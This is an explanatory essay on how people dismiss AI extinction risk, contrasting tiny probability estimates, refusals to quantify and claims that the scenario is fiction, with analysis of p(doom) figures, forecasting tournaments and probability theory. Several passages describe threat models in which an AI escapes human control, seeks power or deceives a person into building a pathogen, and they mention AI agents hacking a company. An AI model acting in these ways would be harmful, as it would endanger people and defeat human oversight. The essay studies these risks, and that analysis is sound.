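# Refusing to quantify AI extinction risk versus asserting a tiny probability

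## What are the three ways of dismissing AI extinction risk?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause the death of every human being, either because people lose control of the systems or because someone turns them into weapons. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces the argument over this risk to online forums of the 1990s. Some of the people who build AI take the risk seriously enough to estimate its probability. Those who dismiss it may say that the probability is tiny, that nobody can give a useful probability, or that the scenario is science fiction and, like the plot of a novel, has no probability. Listeners often confuse these three claims.

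The dispute became front-page news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means an AI system smarter than any human, which nobody has yet built. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

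A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. In the same post, which Stanciuc quotes, he estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that a 10% chance was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% would be "very foolish", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

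Critics responded within days, in three ways. Optimists cited by the Los Angeles Times think the danger is small. They argue that most earlier doomsday scenarios came to nothing because people fixed problems as they emerged, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Talking Points Memo, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, objected that AI researchers were putting odds on things for which they had "no ability or framework to assign probabilities". Philip Ball (2026) rejected the subject itself in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. So did the magazine Prospect, which said the real counter-argument concerned "the framing" rather than the numbers.

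In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation put that question to five experts, and three answered no. Readers can't tell from that answer alone whether an expert has a low probability in mind, distrusts any estimate, or thinks the question is silly.

### Credence, p(doom) and extinction

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction is as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball at random from a bag of ten. Hubinger's 10% is a credence of this kind, which people in the field call p(doom), short for the probability of doom. He did not get it by counting past cases, since there are none, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

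People use "doom" to mean different things. Some mean literal extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the danger, described it to Scripps News as "literally everyone on the planet dying" in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Others mean an existential catastrophe, which also includes the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over society. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, grouped the two when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in a post quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has distinguished between them. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%, as Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI's former top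 safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. His figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's because it includes outcomes in which some people survive.

Forecasts that cite 10% can refer to very different events, with different deadlines. Hubinger gave a probability of "more than 10%" that all humans die within ten years. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also arrived at 10%, but for an event that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years, if developers add no further safeguards. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population.

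The same probability of extinction implies a greater risk when the deadline is shorter. Hinton's earlier estimate, which The Conversation cites, was a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. On *Newsnight* he accepted 10% within one decade, which is a much gloomier view even though the figure matches the bottom of his old range. A 10% risk in each decade compounds over three decades to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, while 20% over three decades is only about 7% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Hinton does not spread it evenly, and he has moved the danger closer. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

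The same group can also give different answers depending on how "doom" is defined. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes a forecasting project in which AI specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth or more of humanity by then. Someone could honestly quote either number as "the experts' p(doom)".

Hubinger and Coxon were also talking about systems that do not exist yet. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", and Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. A critic who points out that today's chatbots cannot kill everyone is therefore not disagreeing with either of them.

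### Three kinds of dismissal

A small-credence statement dismisses the risk by giving extinction by AI a very low probability, or zero. The speaker accepts that the question makes sense and answers it. The *Los Angeles Times*' optimists belong here even though they offered no figure, because they gave reasons to think extinction is unlikely.

Someone who refuses to quantify the risk, by contrast, gives no probability, and may refuse in principle or for practical reasons. People who refuse in principle think that a probability of AI extinction is meaningless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, came close to this view when she told Scripps News that scientific claims "require falsifiability", and that "you need to be able to prove or disprove them". People who refuse for practical reasons accept that a probability may well make sense, but think no available estimate is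 reliable enough to use. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, took roughly this view in the same article, saying that hand-waving about superintelligence is fine in casual conversation but that legislation needs measurable evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended practical refusal at length.

The two forms of refusal need different replies. The reply to an in-principle refusal like Khlaaf's has to show that a one-off event can have a probability at all, since the objection is about whether anything could count as getting the forecast right. That reply doesn't answer Xing, who can agree that credences are meaningful but say that these ones are bad. He needs to see either a forecasting method that works on questions of this sort or a reason to act on poor estimates, neither of which would address Khlaaf's objection.

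A category claim dismisses the extinction scenario as fiction, incoherent or wrongly framed, and therefore as something that can't be given a probability. An article in Prospect places the warnings in a tradition of stories that runs from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. It argues that the AI industry has exploited this tradition to set the terms of debate. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns against building regulation around "a future fantasy".

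Four questions separate the three kinds, and the table applies them to three made-up sentences.

| | "The chance that AI kills everyone this century is below one in a million." | "Nobody can put a number on the chance that AI kills everyone." | "AI killing everyone is a film plot, not a forecast." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Small-credence statement | Refusal to quantify | Category claim |
| Does it put an upper limit on the probability? | Yes: one in a million | No | No |
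| Does it reject high and low numbers alike? | No, only numbers above the limit | Yes | Yes |
| What evidence would change the speaker's mind? | Facts about AI, such as systems that can run a laboratory without people | In-principle form: an argument about probability. Practical form: a forecasting method with a good record | A coherent account of the event and of how it could come about |
| What further premise does it need to support doing nothing? | Precautions cost more than so small a risk justifies | Governments should not act without a usable number | Measures against the scenario would do no good in the real world |

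It is easy to overlook that the middle column has no upper limit. Someone who says that nobody can give a number leaves 0.001% and 60% equally open. Talking Points Memo ridicules the estimates but still calls extinction "a very real risk". Some refusals are not dismissals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, "rejects a polite percentage", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* declines to vouch for anyone's p(doom) and says that even 5% would be more than enough to justify shutting the field down.

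We can be less sure that a category claim sets no limit on the probability, because people use "science fiction" loosely. A speaker who only means "that will never happen" has a credence near zero and belongs in the left-hand column. The sentence in the table counts as a category claim only if its speaker would also reject an estimate of one in a million as an answer to a bad question.

A quick test of a refusal to quantify the risk is whether the speaker rejects high and low numbers alike. Hinton fails this test. He says that nobody can estimate the risk but also that 1% is foolish, so he does have a rough credence, with wide margins and a lower limit. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and prominent sceptic, fails it in the opposite direction. He told Axios that any guess is a wild one, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These claims need not contradict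 each other, since a person can rank two risks without being able to measure either. But the ranking does set an upper limit, because LeCun's credence in AI doom must be lower than his credence in nuclear holocaust.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to have a weaker argument. According to the Chinese column *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, on DoNews, he complained in September that Hinton's predictions are all wrong and that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. A lack of research would undermine a very low number just as much, so the second complaint doesn't support the first. Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that the danger is serious, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

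Of the three kinds of dismissal, only a small probability estimate can be revised in response to news about AI. Xing doubts that an AI system could produce a doomsday virus, because assembling a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and because existing laws regulate the supply chains. Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the work, and Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory. The economics blog Noahpinion adds that specialists tend to mistake what is hard for humans for what is hard in general. A demonstration could change either side's view. If a system took a harmless virus from design to finished product in a controlled test without skilled human help, anyone who had relied on Xing's reasons should raise their estimate.

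The same demonstration would not sway someone who refuses in principle to quantify the risk, and it might not sway someone who makes a category claim either, if their objection is to the concepts. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander cites work in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also argues by analogy that size has many dimensions too, and a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The analogy shows that a loose concept can support a clear comparison when the gap is large enough, but Alexander needs further argument to show that a system on the far side of the gap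 would kill anyone.

None of the three sentences is enough on its own to justify doing nothing. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,300 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the loss), not counting future generations. Governments spend money to prevent fewer deaths than that. To justify doing nothing, the speaker would also have to argue either that the available precautions cost too much for what they achieve, or that decision-makers may treat any probability below some threshold as zero.

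Someone who refuses to quantify the risk still needs a rule for acting without a number, and their conclusion depends mostly on which rule they choose. Xing's rule, no legislation without measurable evidence, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. Aviation puts it on the manufacturer, who has to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Under aviation's rule, the same ignorance about AI risk would be a reason to stop building AI.

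People who make category claims mostly want governments to act. Stilgoe complains that fantasy makes us "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us", and Prospect lists many problems for governments to address, from disinformation and the theft of intellectual property to possible help with bioweapons. These critics have to assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. That may be true of newspaper columns, but it is harder to believe of a rule on who may order synthetic DNA. A government could adopt such a rule to prevent ordinary bioterrorism, and it would also close off one of the routes to extinction that Soares and Larsen describe.

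## What does someone who gives a tiny probability commit themselves to?

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic to have put a number on his dismissal. Lists of p(doom) figures give his estimate as under 0.01% (1 in 10,000), based on a remark from April 2024 in which he also called AI doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. If Ord is right, LeCun's asteroid comparison implies an upper limit a hundred times lower than his number does. In September 2026 LeCun gave Axios a comparison with a nuclear holocaust, which allows a far higher probability because a nuclear holocaust is far more likely than a deadly enough asteroid. He may not have changed his mind between the two remarks, but anyone who cites "under 0.01%" as his present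 view is citing the older one.

LeCun's reasons are partly about what AI can do now. While he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, he called fears of powerful AI "complete B.S." and said that AI was dumber than a cat, according to PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* Hubinger could agree about current AI, since his forecast is about later systems. To conclude that the probability of extinction this century is small, LeCun also has to assume either that progress will be slow or that people will deal with the danger as it appears.

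LeCun seems to hold the second view. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers an exchange between him and Yudkowsky. A commenter doubted that LeCun had ever claimed zero risk, and read him as saying that the problem looks manageable and that people can reconsider if that changes. LeCun did rule out a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system jumps from modest to vastly superhuman ability in a very short time. He called it "utterly impossible". The commenter had some sympathy for this view but thought no one could claim more than "very unlikely".

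Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, gave a 0.1% chance of total extinction in December 2025. That same month, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that what a godlike superintelligence would do seemed "utterly unknowable". His low number came from his argument, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, that an AI advanced enough to run the physical world would also understand that peaceful coexistence would benefit it more than genocide. He pointed out that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and expected the same of smarter AI.

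In March 2026 Smith went back on the podcast Doom Debates with a figure of about 10%. He told its host, Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that he still thought superintelligence very unlikely to kill us. He had left out another route. AI agents that write and run software on command had convinced him that an angry teenager might one day use them to order a set of lethal viruses. His 10% covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and he would have given collapse about 1% before, so the like-for-like rise is tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Even if the argument about motives is sound, the 0.1% would still have been too low, because the teenager's AI needs no motive of its own. Someone who gives a tiny number for extinction makes a claim about every route to it, including those they haven't considered.

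Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker and AI commentator with nearly 60,000 followers on X, put his p(doom) at zero in a debate with Shapira in the autumn of 2026. He first answered "probably 0%", with "maybe 5% on the high end", but Shapira summarized his p(doom) by 2050 as "literally zero". Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate.

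These numbers are consistent only if a person who moves from a body to a computer hasn't died. Someone who defines extinction as the end of the biological species would have to record Narayanan's view as at least 5%, five hundred times LeCun's upper limit. The two definitions differ over whether a mind transferred to a computer is still the same person, an old philosophical question that evidence about AI will not answer. We therefore learn little from a tiny probability until the speaker has said who counts as a survivor.

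Narayanan puts the probability at zero because he sees AI as a multiplayer game. He argues that data centres take money and time to build, and that competition will stop any single system from taking control of the future. He calls the doom scenario a "perpetual motion machine", but perpetual motion would break the law of conservation of energy, whereas his argument relies on how markets usually behave. That argument gives some reason to think a sudden takeover by one AI is less likely. It is much weaker against Smith's example of the teenager, who is an ordinary customer in a competitive market.

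### What the forecasters found

LeCun, Smith and Narayanan each gave their figures in passing or in conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful ones through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, then exchanged arguments with other teams, and the institute offered money for persuading others. Since it could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, it also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came close. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

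The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert gave a chance about eight times as high, 3%, which is the figure Luckbox quotes. News reports don't always distinguish the two groups. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes 0.38% to the superforecasters "and other experts", while IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the same tournament's result as "near 3 per cent".

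Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of argument changed few participants' minds, and that those who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks than the rest. The second finding slightly favours the lower numbers, but people who are good at predicting colleagues' opinions may not be good at predicting the future of AI, and it is disputed whether anyone can measure forecasting skill for such rare events. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped lead the project, gave a more modest reason for collecting the numbers. He wanted a record of how beliefs about existential risk change, similar to the one economists have kept of inflation expectations since the 1960s.

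The superforecasters' median estimate doesn't support LeCun. It is at least 38 times the upper limit he previously gave, and it amounts to more than 30 million expected deaths.

Some small probabilities depend on their deadline. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the worried group gave 20%. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm within a thousand years. Part of that increase comes from the milder outcome and part from the longer period, but it shows that a person can give a tiny probability for this century and still see a fair chance of severe harm later.

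A tiny probability may also depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the figures fall to 0.08% and 1%, so anyone who quotes 0.08% is also assuming slow progress.

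People who made that bet have recently been wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. Some of the experts he spoke to doubt that there is a problem with the forecasting, because all AI capabilities rise together and a string of misses may amount to one mistake. Even if the forecasters are wrong about speed, correcting the error would not bring them to Hubinger's view, because their rapid-progress figure for 2030 is 1%, and that is for an event most of humanity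 could survive.

The newest forecasts come from AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, on 11 September. Several leading models each search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation, and the institute repeats this weekly, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models' estimates of the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people were less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, the economist and columnist Tim Harford reported that month. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050.

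These forecasts also put an upper limit on the probability of extinction, because any event that kills everyone also kills a billion people. The forecasts from AIRO's models therefore conflict with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction alone by 2036. It's hard to know how much they should count against that estimate. When Smith consulted leading AI models before settling on his own number, they first gave 1.5%, and he says he "managed to badger them up to ten percent" by raising one consideration after another. He may have supplied arguments they had missed, or they may have raised the number just because he kept pushing. Harford sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because we can check those and perhaps learn something about the larger ones.

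### Multiplying steps

Multiplying probabilities can easily produce a tiny number. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen: someone builds an AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with our survival, it escapes control, it acquires the means to kill everyone, and it succeeds in using them. A sceptic who gives each step a probability of 10% gets 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At 50% per step the result is about 3%, and at 90% it is 59%. People who differ moderately on every step can therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

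*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* records a change of this sort in one person. A year earlier, its author had considered eleven reasons to expect no catastrophe, such as that AI will improve at a manageable pace or that an unaligned superintelligence will spare us, and put the probability of doom at 3.38%. If doom requires all eleven reasons to fail, 3.38% corresponds to an average chance of about 73% that each one fails, and 17.42% corresponds to an average of about 85%. Hardly anyone can tell a 73% hunch from an 85% one, so the two decimal places mean very little.

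The multiplication is only valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Many estimates go wrong here because the steps tend to share causes. An AI clever enough to escape control is probably also clever enough to get hold of a weapon. If each of the five steps looks 10% likely today, but each step after the first has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%. That is more than 600 times the sceptic's 1 in 100,000.

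A forecast by the statistician Nate Silver shows how this happens. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. A single success can't refute a 2% forecast, but the method was flawed because it didn't raise Trump's odds at the later stages. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his odds at the fourth should be better than even. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

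A multi-step estimate can make each step conditional on the ones before it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this with six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave 65% to advanced AI agents becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% to some of the dangerous ones seeking power in harmful ways, 40% to this disempowering all of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

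Dependence between steps can also lower the estimate. Smith says that incidents of AI agents misbehaving reassure him, because people don't act on a large danger until a small version of it has happened. Some of the forecasters in the 2026 survey likewise expected early incidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a failed escape attempt by an AI makes the later steps less likely. So a sceptic can defend a small product, but has to give some account of how each step affects the next.

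### Why zero is different from small

When Fortune (2026) asked Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim about extinction by AI, she would not give a number. She said "it's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess. Zero differs from a tiny probability because evidence cannot raise it. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new should multiply the odds they gave a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds are zero, they stay at zero whatever the ratio. But someone who starts at one in a million and sees evidence with a ratio of 1,000 should move to about 1 in 1,000, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should take them to about 50%.

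Shapira tried to find out whether Narayanan's zero was of this kind. He asked whether an incident far more shocking than the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 could persuade Narayanan that doom was possible. Narayanan replied that he already expects "way, way crazier things", and confirmed that he completely rules out the death of all humans. The first part of his reply is reasonable, since an expected event gives little reason to change one's mind. But at a credence of exactly zero, an unexpected event would make no difference either.

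Scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts once the outcome is known, show the same difference. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, a person who gave 1% to an event that then occurs loses 2 points, a person who gave one in a million loses 6, and a person who gave zero loses infinitely many. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, barely separates these forecasts, with a penalty of 0.98 for the 1% and 1 for the zero. Nobody could grade a forecast of extinction after it happened. But a forecaster who habitually writes zero for "very unlikely" will eventually do so for something that happens, and under the log score no number of good forecasts can offset that infinite loss.

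Many people who give zero probably mean a very small number. The software engineer Grady Booch has equated his p(doom) with the chance that all the oxygen in his room drifts into a corner and suffocates him. That chance is above zero, though written as a decimal it would begin with more than 10²⁶ zeros. In the 2022 tournament, the lowest superforecaster estimate of extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was 0. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* suspected that the figure had been rounded, and wrote that an astronomically low figure would be fine but an exact zero would be "a pretty bad sign".

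Someone who gives a tiny probability also commits themselves to a prediction about their own future opinions. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Carlsmith noted that when an impressive new model comes out, many people who had not been worried become much more worried. He argued that someone with a low credence should not be able to predict that this will happen to them, because if they expect to become worried later, they should be worried now. A person at 0.1% can have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, since a 1% chance of holding a credence of 10% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. For the blogger who went from 3.38% to 17.42%, the corresponding limit is 19%. Some people should have rises of that size, but if a large share of sceptics have them every time a better model comes out, the sceptics' earlier numbers were too low.

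### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a sceptic who avoids zero and handles the steps correctly can only go so low. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Physicists had produced arguments that the risk was vanishingly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, while the public needs to know the probability of disaster overall. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, they put it like this:

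P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument yields an extinction risk of one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were wrong. The possibility that the argument is right adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is wrong adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times larger and makes up almost the whole total. Refining the argument until it yields one in a trillion would therefore barely change the total. To lower the total much, the sceptic has to either make an error less likely, for instance by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, or give reasons to expect safety even if the argument fails.

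The limit only matters where there is some independent reason for concern, because the 1% is the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. Suppose someone claims that clapping your hands will end the world. Any argument that it won't might contain a mistake, but even if it did, we would still have no reason to believe the claim, so the remaining risk would be minute. Sceptics and worriers disagree about whether there is an independent reason for concern about AI, so they will use different numbers for this probability.

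LeCun once put the risk below 0.01%. Suppose his argument, if sound, makes the risk negligible. If he thinks the risk would be 1% were he wrong, he has to be at least 99% sure of the argument to stay under 0.01%. If he would fall back on Hinton's 10%, he has to be 99.9% sure. Being 99% sure is confident but ordinary, whereas being 99.9% sure means expecting no more than one in a thousand arguments of this quality to fail, about a technology that has repeatedly surprised professional forecasters. Smith's 0.1%, with 10% as the fallback, also required 99% confidence, and within a few months he had found a route that his argument did not cover.

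### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have dismissed an extinction scenario on much firmer grounds than these. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might get hot enough to set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

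Their argument was strong because it applied however a fire in the air began. The fire could spread only if it produced more energy than it lost. The physicists could estimate both quantities from known laws, and they chose assumptions that favoured ignition. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller still recommended further study when they wrote up the work in 1946, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They had good reason to be careful, as American weapons scientists later badly underestimated a hydrogen bomb test. They expected Castle Bravo, in 1954, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert.

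The article uses the 1942 calculation to challenge people who warn about AI, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who thinks a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within a year. It argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and, rightly, that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. But nobody had shown in 1942 that the air would burn, and the physicists still did the work needed to rule ignition out rather than assume it was safe. By their standard, someone who gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million also needs to support that number with a calculation.

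No such calculation exists for AI. LeCun's reasons concern present abilities and future caution, Smith's concern motives, and Narayanan's concern markets. These reasons all support a lower estimate than Hubinger's, but none shows that every route to extinction requires a physically unattainable quantity of something. Smith has suggested that a partial substitute might come from biology. If somebody showed him that it will always be extremely hard to engineer a virus capable of killing nearly everyone, he would lower his estimate without changing his mind about AI. The risk from killer robots would remain, though he considers it a distant second.

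## Can a one-off event such as human extinction have a probability at all?

LeCun, Smith and the superforecasters disagree about the probability of extinction by AI, but they all assume that it has one. People who refuse in principle to quantify the risk reject that assumption, so they object to an estimate of one in a million as much as to Hubinger's 10%. They usually contrast extinction with repeatable events such as dice rolls. We can say that a six has a probability of one in six because we can roll a die thousands of times and count the sixes, but humanity can die out only once, and nobody would be left to record it. Whether this makes a probability of extinction meaningless depends on what a probability is.

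### Probability as a frequency

On the frequency view, a probability is the proportion of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises called such a series a kollektiv and set two conditions for it. First, the proportion must settle towards a fixed value as the series grows, and that value is the probability. Second, the proportion must stay the same if someone picks out cases by a rule based only on earlier results, so no gambling system can work. A series that strictly alternates between heads and tails has a stable proportion of one half, but it isn't a kollektiv, because anyone could win every time by betting on heads after each tail.

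Von Mises concluded that no single event has a probability by itself. An insurer who observes a large group of healthy 40-year-old men can state the probability of death within that group, but not the probability that one of them, considered alone, will die. He also declined to apply the theory to whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because that is an isolated fact. Extinction by AI is at least as isolated, so on this view Hubinger's 10% is not a probability, because there is no group of cases for it to describe.

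But he did not want to stop people from calling single events probable. He compared the word to "energy", which physicists define narrowly and everyone else uses loosely, with no harm to either group. A follower of von Mises can therefore object to presenting Hubinger's 10% as a result of probability theory, but has no reason to object if Hubinger thinks extinction is fairly probable in the everyday sense.

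The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) questioned part of von Mises's reasoning, using the example of a Mr Smith who turned 40 that year. Von Mises had argued that we can't ask for Mr Smith's chance of reaching 41 because he is an English man, a European and a human being, and each of those groups has a different death rate. Broad thought this argument was relevant to a different point. If Mr Smith belongs to many groups, the question about his chance has too many answers rather than none.

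For extinction by AI, the answers are much further apart. If we class AI with other new technologies, the frequency of extinction is zero, because none has yet killed everyone. If we class humans with other species, the frequency is more than 99%, because that share of species has died out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject these forecasts for practical reasons, think we can learn nothing about superintelligence from such comparisons. But they concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the lack of a reference class, a set of similar past cases to count, is "a matter of degree, not kind". Insurers price accidents from the records of similar drivers, even though no two drivers are identical. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could class a Greek exit with other failed negotiations. Someone who says that one-off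 events have no probability has to explain how different from past cases an event must be before its probability becomes meaningless.

Asteroid risk is also a problem for the view that extinction cannot have a probability in principle. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, and one could do so only once. But scientists can still estimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones, and can work out roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that estimate already accepts that human extinction can have a probability. If they still reject a probability of extinction by AI, their objection must be about evidence, namely that there is no comparable record of smaller cases or physical theory for AI.

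Khlaaf objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A 10% forecast of extinction fails this test, since neither extinction nor survival would contradict it, but so does the claim that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six. A fair die could roll a thousand times without a six, but the probability is about 1 in 10⁷⁹, so we would reject the claim after such a run. We can test forecasters in a similar way, by collecting hundreds of events to which they gave 10% and checking whether about a tenth of them happened. We can't test a single forecast this way, whether it gives a 10% chance of extinction or a 30% chance of rain tomorrow.

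### Probability as a degree of belief

On the subjective view, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something. The philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this view in 1926, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it a full theory of choice in 1954. De Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that it is in people's minds and not in the dice. On this view, it makes sense to ask how probable it is that Napoleon existed, and a historian who has read the sources will give a probability close to 1.

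Ramsey measured beliefs by what people do. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who has picked a road and sees someone across the fields who could confirm the way. Suppose asking takes 10 minutes and the wrong road would add an hour. A traveller who wants to save time should ask when the chance of being on the wrong road is more than one in six. One who walks on without asking behaves like someone with a credence below one in six, even if they have never thought of a number.

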